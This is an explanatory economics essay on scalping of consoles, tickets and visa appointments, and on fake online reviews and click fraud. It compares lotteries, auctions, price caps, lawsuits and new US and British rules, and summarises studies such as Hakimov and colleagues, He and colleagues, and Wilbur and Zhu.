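Sellers could raise prices until demand fell to match supply, but many prefer not to. A console maker earns money later from games and does not want to anger its customers. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), Eric Budish says that an artist may also have good reasons to charge fans less than they would pay. He is puzzled that artists do this and still let resellers collect the difference.

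### Invitations and paid reservations

Sony and Amazon both sold some PlayStation 5 consoles by invitation. Customers requested an invitation, and those the company chose had a limited time to buy. Sony considered how people had used their PlayStation accounts, and Amazon considered an account's age and purchase history. A faster bot was no advantage under this system, so scalpers needed accounts with a convincing history.

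However, purchase history can mislead a seller. The accounts that Ticketmaster linked to the broker REPS had bought an average of 96 concert tickets each, so a system that rewarded frequent buyers would have put them near the front of the queue. Years of playing games are probably harder to fake than a purchase history, but honest people buying their first console would do badly under either test.

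Neither company seems to have published figures on how many invited buyers resold their consoles. Sony could make a rough estimate because it can see which account first uses a console, though it would have to allow for consoles given as gifts.

From July 2021, Valve took $5 reservations for the Steam Deck, a handheld games computer that cost $399 or more, and limited each account to one. For the first two days, it accepted only accounts that had bought something from its Steam shop before June. When a Deck was ready, the customer had three days to pay the rest before Valve offered it to the next person.

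The $5 payment was a weak barrier, because a scalper could make 1,000 reservations by tying up only $5,000. Hakimov and colleagues argue that a small refundable payment will not stop scalping when demand is high, since the scalper can add the cost to the resale price. The rule about older accounts probably did more to limit scalping, because nobody could create an eligible account after hearing about the sale.

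Reservations also did not run out, so a late customer had to wait longer but could still expect a Deck at the normal price. This limited what a reseller could charge. Valve dropped the queue in October 2022, once it could make enough Decks to meet demand, but that does not show how many of the earlier Decks went to resellers.

### Drawing lots for appointments

The best evidence on replacing a queue with a lottery concerns visa appointments. In 2014, when many Syrian refugees in Beirut were applying for German visas, consular officials noticed that slots disappeared almost immediately, yet many of the people who had supposedly booked them never came. Scalpers charged up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. The German Foreign Office asked economists for help, which led to a paper by Hakimov and colleagues, published in final form in 2021.

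Scalpers can sell consulate appointments even though consulates check identity at the door, because most booking sites immediately reopen cancelled slots. The scalper books a slot under an invented name, finds a paying client, cancels, and immediately rebooks the slot under the client's name. The Foreign Office tried waiting before it reopened cancelled slots, but this failed because the scalper was still the fastest to find them.

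Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting requests for a day and drawing the winners at random. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw. The scalper can still cancel a booking made in a false name, but the client is then no more likely than any other applicant to get the slot.

Suppose 200 people enter a lottery for 100 appointments, so each has a 50% chance. If a scalper adds 9,800 false names, the scalper can expect to win 98 of the appointments but cannot transfer any of them. Everyone else's chance falls to 1%, including that of clients who paid the scalper. The scalper serves clients best by entering only their real names, which gives them the same chance as applying for free.

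The proposal needs both the draw and the delay in reusing cancelled slots. If slots still went to whoever booked first, clients could give the scalper their real names in advance and the scalper would book every slot for them. The scalper could also fill the draw with false entries and sell the winning ones if nobody checked names.

The researchers tested their idea on 240 people in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. They formed 40 groups, each with one scalper and five people who might need an appointment. Four slots were available in every round, and either three or five people wanted one. An appointment was worth 50 to 100 points to each person. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. For example, a scalper who sold all four slots at 60 points each made a profit of 90 points.

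Every group played each of the four combinations of booking system and demand for five rounds, then repeated all four. The table shows the results of the second pass, when the players had already tried every combination.

| Booking system | People wanting four slots | Scalpers who entered | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Five | 79% | 22.8 points |
| First come, first served | Three | 47% | Negative |
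| Daily draw | Five | 20.5% | −22.7 points |
| Daily draw | Three | 7.5% | −10 points |

When the draw first replaced the queue, with five people wanting slots, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered in the opening round. By the last round of the second pass, only six entered. Across both passes, scalpers entered this version of the draw 137 times and profited twice, by 15 points each time.

All groups played in the same order, so experience could explain some of the fall. But most scalpers returned when the researchers restored the queue, and left again when the draw came back, so the booking rule is the most likely cause.

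Scalpers also earned less under the queue than theory predicted (22.8 points rather than about 70), because some people refused to buy even when the price was lower than the appointment's value to them. The researchers think these people were trying to discourage the scalper. Someone who needs a visa to join their family may be less willing to refuse.

The draw deters scalpers by removing their profit, so it would not stop someone who simply wanted to waste the consulate's time. In the paper's model, applying under a false name is free, so a saboteur could fill the draw with false names and leave officials waiting for people who do not exist. The researchers consider a scalper who threatens to flood the draw unless somebody pays, and find that a small charge for each application would remove that threat. The charge would also raise the cost of sabotage, though some people who need these appointments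 have very little money.

### The case for auctions

A seller who wants to eliminate the scalper's profit can let buyers bid. Ticketmaster introduced auctions for some of the best concert seats in 2003. Bhave and Budish compared the auction prices for 576 concerts in 2007 with eBay resale prices for tickets in the same section and row.

Tickets in the auctions sold for an average of $274, and a reseller who bought at that price would have made about $6 a ticket. The same seats would have cost $145 at Ticketmaster's fixed prices, which would have left a reseller a profit of $136. The most experienced 1% of bidders made $19 a ticket in the auctions, which may be a fair return for their time and risk.

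Another advantage of auctions is that extra accounts are of little use, because a broker with 1,000 accounts still has to outbid the fans for every seat. An auction therefore works even if the site can't tell customers apart, as long as bidders have to pay what they bid.

However, auctions may leave fans as a group worse off. Budish gives the example of a $50 ticket that resells for $200 (American Economic Association). In an auction, a fan who would have got it for $50 by luck must pay about $200 or stay at home. A fan who would have bought from a reseller saves some fees. Most of the $150 that would have gone to the reseller goes to the artist. An auction is less wasteful than a race between bots, but it doesn't help someone who has only $50.

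Auctions have almost disappeared from concert ticketing. Bhave and Budish found very few after 2011, and none when they checked arena and stadium concerts in five large American cities in July 2017. They suggest that fans find fixed prices simpler and many people consider ticket auctions distasteful. Inexperienced bidders also sometimes paid far too much because each winner paid their own bid. Charging everyone in a row the same price would have reduced this problem. Bhave and Budish add that Ticketmaster was by then collecting 20–25% of the full price of each resale, so it may have gained more from sharing scalpers' profits than from eliminating them.

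Auctions make even less sense for visas or hospital appointments, which governments want to offer on equal terms to rich and poor. That objection is weaker for scarce memory kits, and a shop that auctioned them would keep the markup that otherwise goes to scalpers, but customers would blame the shop for the high price.

### Names on tickets

An artist who wants to keep prices low can instead make tickets hard to resell. Tickets to Miley Cyrus's 2007 tour cost at most $64 and sold out in about 12 minutes, and some resellers then asked more than $2,000. For her 2009 tour, Disney linked each ticket to a credit card that the buyer had to show at the venue.

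Printing the buyer's name on a concert ticket prevents resale, much as an identity check does for a consulate appointment. But a fan who falls ill must be able to return the ticket, and the organiser has to sell it again without letting a broker pass it to a client. Putting returned tickets into a new draw, as Hakimov and colleagues suggest for appointments, would solve this if fans returned them early enough. Without a good way to return tickets, seats stay empty. Bhave and Budish cite the 2012 London Olympics as a warning, because large blocks of seats stood empty when corporate sponsors left many of their tickets unused.

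Consoles and memory chips are harder to protect from scalpers than appointments are, because whoever has the product can use it. A lottery for consoles therefore has only half the protection of the appointment system. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, describe the same weakness in lotteries for Olympic and football World Cup tickets. Organisers cannot always check identity at the gate, so scalpers flood these lotteries with entries and sell the tickets they win.

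### Resale price caps

A cap on resale prices directly limits scalpers' profit. If nobody can resell a £50 ticket for more than £50 plus the original fees, a broker has no reason to buy it, however many accounts they have. The cap works only if sellers who charge more are caught.

The British government plans such a cap, but as of early December 2026 it is not law. In DCMS's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026), the culture department said that it would bring a bill to Parliament within weeks. Touting is the British word for scalping. The bill would:

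- ban the resale of tickets to live events for more than the original price plus unavoidable fees
- stop people from reselling more tickets than they were allowed to buy
- make resale platforms, including social media companies, enforce the rules or risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

It would also cap the fees that resale platforms charge. Otherwise a platform could keep the ticket price at £50 and add a £100 service fee. The UK government recognised this risk when it set out the plan in November 2025.

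The government had promised to publish a draft first, which would have given Parliament more time to examine it. *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Resale Price Cap* (Clark, 2026) reports that the government dropped that step and has not answered a parliamentary call to investigate competition in the original sale of tickets. Ticketmaster supports action on resale and says it has capped resale prices on its own British site at face value since 2018. The law would therefore cost it less than it would cost its rivals in resale.

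Ireland and the Australian state of Victoria already have caps on ticket resale prices, but the evidence about their effects is weak. A sponsored article in the New Statesman (2025) cites research by the consultancy Bradshaw Advisory, which found that 13.6% of consumers in those two places reported being scammed, compared with 3.8% in the UK. Opponents argue that a cap drives fans from regulated sites to strangers on social media.

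According to Pearson's *Ticket resales*, the figures come from polling. A comparison between countries cannot show what a cap changed, because people in Ireland may have reported more ticket fraud than people in Britain even before the cap. The article also warns that caps could raise annual losses in England and Wales from £70 million to £280 million. Even if the caps caused the whole difference between the two rates, multiplying £70 million by the ratio between them would give only about £250 million. A guest post in Pollstar (2025) describes the research as part of a lobbying campaign by the resale companies viagogo and StubHub International, and says that ticket fraud on social media is already common in places without a cap.

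Ireland is also an imperfect guide to Britain because Britain has professional touts, who have much more to lose than occasional sellers and may work harder to get around the law. Before Ireland's cap, industry sources told its Department of Enterprise that most resellers there sold only a few tickets now and then.

### Lotteries and false entries

In October 2026 the British singer Raye announced a single concert at the Royal Albert Hall in London, with about 5,000 tickets. The presale list received 1.8 million sign-ups. Raye blamed touts using AI bots and scrapped the original presale, according to IBTimes UK's *RAYE Changes Ticket Pre-Sale After 'AI Bots' and Scalpers Flood Sign-Ups* (2026). kmfm's *Raye says Royal Albert Hall gig sign-up was 'overwhelmed' by ticket touts* (2026) reported that the organisers planned to check the list by hand.

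Viply's *RAYE macht Ticket-Bots für Ansturm auf exklusives London-Konzert verantwortlich* (2026) quotes Raye as saying that there were hundreds of thousands of fake registrations, not that all 1.8 million were fake. The touts may not have needed AI, since an ordinary script can fill in a sign-up form.

If the organisers draw *S* seats at random from *n* honest entries and *m* false ones, an honest entrant's chance falls from *S*/*n* to *S*/(*n* + *m*). If 500,000 of the sign-ups were false and each winner got one ticket, the false entries would have reduced a fan's chance from 1 in 260 to 1 in 360, and touts would have won about 1,400 tickets. Most fans would have missed out even without the false entries. The harm could be much greater in a less popular lottery. With 50,000 honest entries for the same number of seats, 500,000 false ones would cut a fan's chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 110.

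A lottery thus gives the advantage to scalpers with many identities instead of those with the fastest bots, but it also makes each identity less valuable. A broker whose account reaches the front of an online queue can usually buy tickets, while an account in a lottery usually wins nothing. If a ticket brings the broker £200 and the chance of winning is 1 in 360, an entry is worth about 56 pence.

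Touts will keep adding entries until the cost of another entry equals its expected gain. The table shows the result for 5,000 seats, 50,000 honest entries and a resale gain of £200 a ticket. All the inputs are invented except the number of seats.

| Identity cost per entry | False entries | A fan's chance | Touts' share of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 1,950,000 | 1 in 400 | 97.5% |
| £5 | 150,000 | 1 in 40 | 75% |
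| £10 | 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 50% |
| £20 | 0 | 1 in 10 | 0% |

Touts stay out when an entry costs at least as much as a fan's chance of winning an honest draw multiplied by the resale gain. Here that is a tenth of £200, or £20. But touts can reuse an account in many lotteries. If a £20 account lasts for 20 draws, each entry costs only £1, and touts would win 95% of the tickets.

The organisers can reduce the work of checking by drawing names first and asking only the people drawn for identity documents. Looking at each of 1.8 million entries for ten seconds would take 5,000 hours. If 500,000 were false, the organisers would have to draw about 6,900 names to find 5,000 real people, and spending five minutes on each would take about 580 hours. A perfect check would restore every fan's chance to 1 in 260, however many false entries there were, and would also stop a saboteur who wanted to leave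 the hall empty. It would not stop a tout who paid real people to enter and collect the tickets, unless those people also had to attend the concert.

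## Fake reviews bought and sold

Some sellers on Amazon buy reviews from real customers. The customer orders the product through an ordinary account, so it looks like a normal sale to Amazon, and gives it five stars. The seller then refunds the price, and the customer keeps the product for free.

Buyers and sellers of fake reviews often meet in private Facebook groups. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) counted about 23 active groups on an average day in 2020. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, though many people belonged to several groups. Reviewers interviewed for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) belonged to six groups on average, and three-quarters had entered the trade through targeted Facebook advertisements.

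Amazon has at times allowed sellers to give products away in return for honest, openly labelled reviews. In the Facebook groups, sellers refund buyers only for five-star reviews, and the reviewers, some of whom never open the box, don't disclose the refund.

### What one review costs

A seller who buys a fake review pays for more than the product. Sherry He and colleagues give the example of two products that both sell for $25, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. For each, the seller refunds the reviewer the price, the sales tax and the PayPal fee, and gets back $23 from Amazon after its 8% commission.

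| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Production | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Sales tax | $1.64 | $1.64 |
| PayPal fee | $0.73 | $0.73 |
| Amazon's commission | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| **Cost of one fake review** | **$19.37** | **$24.37** |
| Profit on an ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The trade therefore suits goods that are cheap to make and sell at a high markup. Sellers of about 15% of the products also paid the reviewer cash, an average of $6.24. The calculation leaves out the risk that Amazon will close the seller's account.

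### What happened to 1,500 products

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked products at random from the Facebook groups and found them on Amazon. This gave the researchers about 1,500 products whose sellers were known to be buying reviews. They tracked each product's ratings, sales rank and place in search results, and compared these with those of 2,714 competing products whose sellers they had not seen buying reviews.

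Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated. The typical one had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, although earlier fake reviews may have raised it.

Once a seller started recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. The product also moved up in Amazon's search results and largely stayed there for at least two months after the seller stopped recruiting.

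Paid reviewers' own purchases could explain much of the sales increase. These products had been getting five or six reviews a week, so when reviews doubled they got five or six more, while sales rose by only four. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the sales figures cover only some of the products. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, which may also have raised sales.

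Amazon's deletion of an unusually large number of reviews in mid-March 2020 allowed a better test. The researchers identified 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around then and gained few or no reviews from it. Products whose sellers had recruited at other times ended up with a sales rank about 31% lower than these 74, which means higher sales. (The manuscript gives the difference as 45.5%, which is how much higher the rank of the 74 products was.) Sellers in both groups were paying people to buy, so the comparison should exclude most of the effect of those purchases.

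The deletions coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the United States, which changed what people bought. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected all products alike, and found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the deletions had happened four weeks earlier or later. Fake reviews therefore probably raise sales, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 74 products for comparison.

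When recruiting stopped, sales fell and ratings dropped below their original level. The share of one-star reviews rose most for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after recruiting ended, more than a fifth of their new ratings were one star.

The products' low ratings after real customers tried them suggest that many of those customers had bought something worse than they expected. Some economists have argued that fake reviews can work like advertising, by getting a good new product noticed. If that were their main use, the products should have kept their ratings.

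### Deletion and the "verified purchase" label

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews for these products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos than the rest, which matches what sellers asked for, so Amazon was probably removing many of the fake ones. But the median time to deletion was 53 days, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Sellers had already made the extra sales by the time the reviews disappeared. The March 2020 deletions suggest that deleting reviews works much better when it is done quickly.

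The "verified purchase" label, which shows that the reviewer bought the item on Amazon, did little to distinguish real reviews from fake ones, because the people who wrote the fake reviews had also bought the products. The label appeared on 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted and 96% of those it kept.

Amazon says it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025, but this count, like counts of blocked bots, does not measure how many got through.

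### Hostile reviews and extortion

The verified-purchase label is more useful against sellers who want to damage a rival. To get a verified one-star review of a rival's $25 product, a seller must pay someone $27.37 to buy it. If the product costs $15 to make, the rival earns $8 from that sale. Customers put off by the review may go to any of dozens of other sellers, so the attacker gets only part of the benefit. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which also draws on Facebook groups, reports that Amazon sellers there bought only positive reviews. Sellers who wanted to hurt a rival may have used more private channels.

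Attacking a competitor with fake reviews costs less on sites where reviewers don't have to buy anything. In 2014 Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Hotels near small independent competitors had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests that some of those competitors had written them.

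Anyone with an account can also review a business on Google Maps, and extortionists exploit this. In July 2022, restaurants in several American cities received one-star ratings with no text, followed by emails offering to remove the ratings for a $75 Google Play gift card. Map Observer's *Fighting the Google Review Extortion Scam* (2026) describes this kind of attack as a current threat to local businesses.

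A one-star review lowers a high average much more than a five-star review raises it. If a restaurant has 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, ten one-star reviews cut the average to 4.18, and the restaurant then needs 70 new five-star reviews to get back to 4.5. The same ten reviews would lower a restaurant with 1,000 reviews only to 4.47, so a threat to post one-star reviews works best against small or new businesses.

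Ten accounts cost $5 at the 50 cents each assumed in the toy example, so a $75 demand makes money if more than one victim in 15 pays. Some will, because $75 may be less than a restaurant loses in an evening. But victims have no reason to pay if the platform removes the reviews within hours.

Google now has a form for reporting extortion, and Map Observer's *Google Business Profile Spam Review Alerts* (2026) reports that Google also emails businesses when it detects a sudden increase in spam reviews. The form is less useful against a rival, who has no reason to demand money. The owner then has to persuade Google that the reviewers were never customers, which is hard for a café that keeps no record of who came in.

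### Reviews written by language models

A language model can write a plausible review for a fraction of a cent. This saves little in the Amazon trade, because none of the $19.37 in the example pays for writing. On sites that let anyone post, an attacker pays for little besides the account and the text, so cheap text matters more there.

Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* reports that the software flagged 909 of them. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star.

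The estimate depends on how often the software is wrong. If it mistakenly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, about 290 of the 909 would be errors. Not every AI-written review is fake, since a real customer may use a chatbot to correct their grammar or translate their review. A reviewer from a Facebook group may also write a fake review without AI.

People seem unable to tell AI-written reviews from human ones by the text alone. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 25 Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model, which they had prompted to imitate real reviews, including their spelling mistakes. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised 66% of the human reviews but only 36% of the AI ones.

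Participants were better at spotting AI-written praise than AI-written complaints, apparently because they were already suspicious of glowing reviews. Readers may therefore believe a false complaint more readily than false praise, which puts businesses under attack at a disadvantage.

Seven AI models did no better on the same reviews, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. Together they recognised only 9% of the AI-written reviews. The o1 model, which had written them, recognised almost none.

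These results are weak evidence about the best detectors available now. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and none was specially trained for the task. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to detect fake reviews did well, but also studies in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar model. The experiment used only 50 reviews. The researchers could not check whether reviewers had been paid, so some of the "real" reviews may have been bought.

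### Tracing reviewers across products

A detector that analyzes reviewers' accounts instead of the text of their reviews does not have this problem. Sellers who recruit in the same Facebook group hire from the same pool of people, so their products share more reviewers than they would by chance.

Suppose 100 unrelated products each get 50 reviews. If the reviewers are drawn at random from ten million customers, there will be, on average, about one case of two products sharing a reviewer. If all the sellers recruit from the same group of 16,000 members, there will be about 770. Real shoppers don't choose products at random, since new parents, for example, buy many of the same things, but few shoppers would have a reason to review the same humidifier, dog brush and bug zapper within a month.

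Better-written reviews don't hide this pattern. To avoid it, a seller needs new reviewers for every product, but the sellers in He and colleagues' study wanted people with a history of reviews, partly because such reviewers look more trustworthy. Accounts with a believable history and no link to other bought reviews are scarce, and a language model cannot create years of past purchases. It could help a broker run many accounts that slowly build up such histories, but each account would still have to buy things.

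This approach probably works less well against extortion on Google Maps. An attacker can use ten new accounts once and abandon them, leaving few connections to trace. A platform could give reviews from new accounts less weight, but honest people's first reviews would then count for less too.

### Suing the brokers

Amazon says it took legal action against 115 review brokers over two years. In 2024 a court in Milan shut down one site, Realreviews.it, and banned its operator from doing similar work. The following year Amazon and Tripadvisor sued the operators of another Italian site, alleging that it refunded customers who left five-star reviews.

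Such suits can shut down a broker while the wider trade continues. During their study, He and colleagues saw Facebook delete review groups and new ones quickly appear. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* reports that, after Amazon sued, Facebook removed most of the more than 100 groups identified in the study. Yet *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, says the trade still operates "in plain sight", often through Facebook. The Project campaigns against large platforms, but the report's description matches the earlier research.

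The price of a fake review would be a better measure of whether lawsuits deter the trade than the number of lawsuits filed. If brokers and reviewers feared being sued, sellers would have to offer more than a refund for a review.

### New rules in the United States and Britain

A US rule in force since 21 October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also forbids using threats to get bad reviews removed, according to BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026). A platform that merely hosts fake reviews does not break the rule. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026).

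As with the BOTS Act, the maximum penalty is in theory more than enough to deter sellers. If one fake review of the $15 product brings in four extra sales, the seller gains $12.63, so a one-in-4,000 chance of the maximum penalty would wipe out the profit. But He and colleagues found that 84% of the products whose sellers they could trace came from China, where a small exporter has little reason to fear an American regulator.

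The FTC began with ten warning letters in December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the two cases that followed, both against American companies.

- In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. It also alleged that the company gave customers free products for five-star reviews and used bots to post comments on social media. The settlement set a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight and its owners must pay $750,000, according to the FTC, because they cannot afford the rest.
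- In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. The FTC says it created thousands of online profiles for local repair firms that did not exist, and posted false five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star ones. These are allegations that no court has yet decided.

TruHeight's payment, which also covers the health claims, comes to $250 a review if "several thousand" means 3,000. The Premium Home Service case is closer to sabotage in its effects, though the alleged aim was profit. The profiles allegedly diverted tens of thousands of people searching for a local electrician or plumber, and honest tradespeople presumably lost some of that work.

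The FTC has also backed away from holding the makers of writing software responsible. In 2024 it sued Rytr because some subscribers had allegedly used the company's AI tool to produce hundreds or even thousands of reviews, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*. The FTC settled the case, then cancelled the settlement order on its own initiative in December 2025, which DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. This leaves the businesses that post or buy the reviews as the main targets.

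Britain has banned fake reviews since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Unlike the US rule, the act also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In 2025, Google and Amazon formally promised the regulator that they would do more about fake reviews.

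In TechRadar's *I'm an AI expert and here's why fake AI reviews are going*, Pangram's chief executive complains that neither the act nor the regulator's 109-page draft guidance mentions AI. The omission may not matter much, because a review by someone who never used the product is false whether a person or a model wrote it. A rule against AI-written text would also catch honest customers who used AI to help with their English.

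The British approach puts pressure on the companies that can see the accounts and purchases and can act against a seller in Shenzhen. It also counters Amazon's conflict of interest, which is like the one the FTC alleges at Ticketmaster. Amazon earns its $2 commission even when the seller refunds the buyer.

### Who pays for mistakes

A platform under pressure to delete fake reviews will delete some real ones. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of 2.7 million reviews. If the 1.95% rate applies to the whole sample, about 53,000 reviews disappeared within a week. Some were presumably fake, and some reviewers may have deleted their own.

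When fake reviews are rare, a larger share of the reviews a filter deletes are real. Suppose a filter removes 80% of fake reviews and 2% of real ones. Among 1,000 reviews of which 100 are fake, it deletes 80 fake reviews and 18 real ones. If only ten are fake, it deletes eight fake reviews and about 20 real ones. A filter that works well in a product category with many fake reviews can therefore do more harm than good in one with few.

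The business bears most of that harm. It cannot easily ask a customer to write the review again, and losing one matters more to a café with 12 reviews than to a chain with 5,000. The platform loses almost nothing, so it has little financial reason to run a good appeals process.

Fake reviews can hurt honest sellers even when no reviews are deleted. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) combined data on products with purchased reviews with an experiment on what shoppers believe. Shoppers often trusted products with fake reviews and suspected products with honest ones, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. A good product with a genuine 4.8-star average may therefore lose sales because other sellers buy fake reviews. Fake reviews could also mislead AI agents that choose products by their ratings.

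Harsher punishment could create another problem by giving sellers a way to sabotage competitors. Amazon could, as He and colleagues point out, push products with bought reviews down its search results, which would take away the most lasting benefit they found. But Amazon can see only that a product received suspicious praise, not who paid for it. If the penalty were automatic, a seller could trigger it by buying five-star reviews for a competitor's product. At $27.37 each for a $25 product, 20 such reviews would cost about $550, which a seller might pay to push a successful competitor off the first page.

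## Click fraud and fake music streams

A business that advertises on a search engine usually pays each time somebody clicks on its ad. Businesses bid for a word or phrase, called a keyword, and set a daily budget. When somebody searches for that keyword, the search engine shows the highest bidders' ads. Once clicks have used up an advertiser's budget, its ad disappears until the next day. Search engines also place ads on other companies' websites and pay the owners, known as publishers, for the clicks.

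### Two ways to profit from a false click

*Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) reports that in a 2006 survey, 42% of search advertising agencies said they had been victims of click fraud. Most of these had seen publishers inflate their own income, and about half had seen competitors drain a rival's budget.

In this example with invented numbers, a plumber pays $5 per click on a search ad and has a daily budget of $100. Twenty people click during the day, one in ten hires the plumber, and each job brings in $150 before advertising costs. One morning a competitor clicks on the ad 15 times. That uses up $75, so the ad disappears after five real clicks. The table shows the average result, with and without a refund from the search engine that evening.

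| | Normal day | Attack | Attack, then refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Income from jobs | $300 | $75 | $75 |
| Advertising bill | $100 | $100 | $25 |
| **Plumber's profit** | **$200** | **−$25** | **$50** |

The refund covers only a third of the plumber's $225 loss, because the other 15 customers have already gone elsewhere. If five of them click on the competitor's ad, at $4 a click, and hire at the same rate, the competitor makes $55. Wilbur and Zhu argue that this gain is the main reason to use up a rival's budget. Raising the rival's costs is not worth the trouble by itself, but once the rival's ad is gone, the competitor can move up the page without paying more per click.

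If a publisher made the same 15 clicks on its own site and received 60% of the price, it would earn $45 and the plumber would still lose $75.

Some people click on ads only to do damage. A textbook chapter, *Search Engines, Ad Networks, and Fraud*, describes a blogger who urged readers to search for a Japanese term for credit cards and click on the card companies' ads. According to the chapter, Google noticed the unusual pattern, traced it to the blogger and stopped it without harm to the advertisers. The clicks stood out because so many people suddenly did the same thing, whereas fifteen clicks on a local plumber's ad would be much harder to notice.

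### When a search engine gains from false clicks

A search engine collects money for every false click it fails to detect. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that advertisers would eventually lower their bids to allow for bad clicks, so one "perfect economic solution" was to let the fraud happen. Google soon denied in a blog post that it would do this. That year it paid $90 million to settle a lawsuit over click fraud.

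Wilbur and Zhu tested Schmidt's reasoning with a model of two advertisers competing for one ad position. The higher bidder wins but pays the lower bidder's price, as in a simplified version of the auctions Google used. Let *V* be the extra profit the losing bidder would make from a day in that position, *n* the number of real clicks and *r* the number of false ones. If both advertisers know *r*, the losing bidder offers

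*V* / (*n* + *r*)

per click. The winner pays this price for all *n* + *r* clicks, so the search engine earns *V* however many clicks are false. With *V* at $200 and 100 real clicks, the price is $2. Another 25 false clicks lower it to $1.60, and 125 clicks at $1.60 still cost $200. Schmidt was right in this case.

Advertisers do not usually know how many false clicks to expect. Suppose there are none on three days out of four, and 100 on the fourth. The effect on the search engine then depends on how closely matched the two advertisers are:

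- If the position is worth $200 to both, the winner protects itself with a budget that runs out after 100 clicks. On a bad day its ad disappears halfway through, and the loser takes over the position for free. Losing the auction is now less of a disappointment, so both advertisers bid less. The price falls to $1.50, and the search engine earns $150 a day.
- If the position is worth $1,000 to the winner and $200 to the loser, the winner cannot afford to disappear for half a day, so it sets no effective limit. The loser bids $1.75. The winner pays $175 on a good day and $350 on a bad one, and the search engine earns an average of $218.75.

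A search engine therefore has a strong reason to fight click fraud on a general keyword such as "hotel", which many companies value equally. It has less reason to do so when one company values a keyword far more than anyone else does, as with its own brand name.

But the $218.75 is income before the search engine pays publishers. If all the false clicks happen on publishers' sites, all the real ones happen on the search engine's own pages, and publishers receive 60% of the income from their sites, the search engine keeps $192.50, less than the $200 it would earn without fraud. It gains from the fraud only if the publishers' share is below about 43%, or if the false clicks come from advertisers' competitors on its own results page. Wilbur and Zhu mention these payments but leave them out of their main comparison.

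The model also shows why advertisers find it hard to protect themselves. A small budget limits what a dishonest publisher can take, but it lets a competitor remove the ad with fewer clicks.

*An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* reaches the more favourable conclusion that better filtering benefits search engines as well as advertisers and publishers, which gives search engines a reason to invest in it. Its model focuses on rewarding publishers who generate honest clicks, whereas Wilbur and Zhu focus on how advertisers bid. The two conclusions could each hold for different keywords.

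Advertisers cannot easily check which model fits their case. A search engine that explained exactly how it detects false clicks would also show fraudsters how to avoid detection. Wilbur and Zhu therefore recommend a neutral auditor who could examine the methods in confidence, much as outside companies measure television audiences. They also suggest paying publishers a share of revenue instead of a fixed sum per click, so that publishers would lose revenue when fraud drove down bids. This incentive is weak in a network with thousands of sites, because each publisher bears very little of the fall in bids that its own fraud causes.

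*Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) analyses another option, paying publishers later. The delay gives the network more time to detect fraud and withhold payment. The publisher who makes $45 a day from false clicks would collect $1,350 if the network paid daily and caught the fraud after 30 days, but nothing if the network paid 60 days late. Honest publishers would also have to wait two months for their money, which is hardest on small sites.

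### Methbot and 3ve

Advertisers also buy space by the number of people who see an ad. Much of this trade passes through chains of intermediaries, so an advertiser may never deal directly with the site that shows its ad. In November 2018 American prosecutors charged eight men over two schemes that exploited this, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. The men allegedly posed as advertising networks and faked the websites and the visitors.

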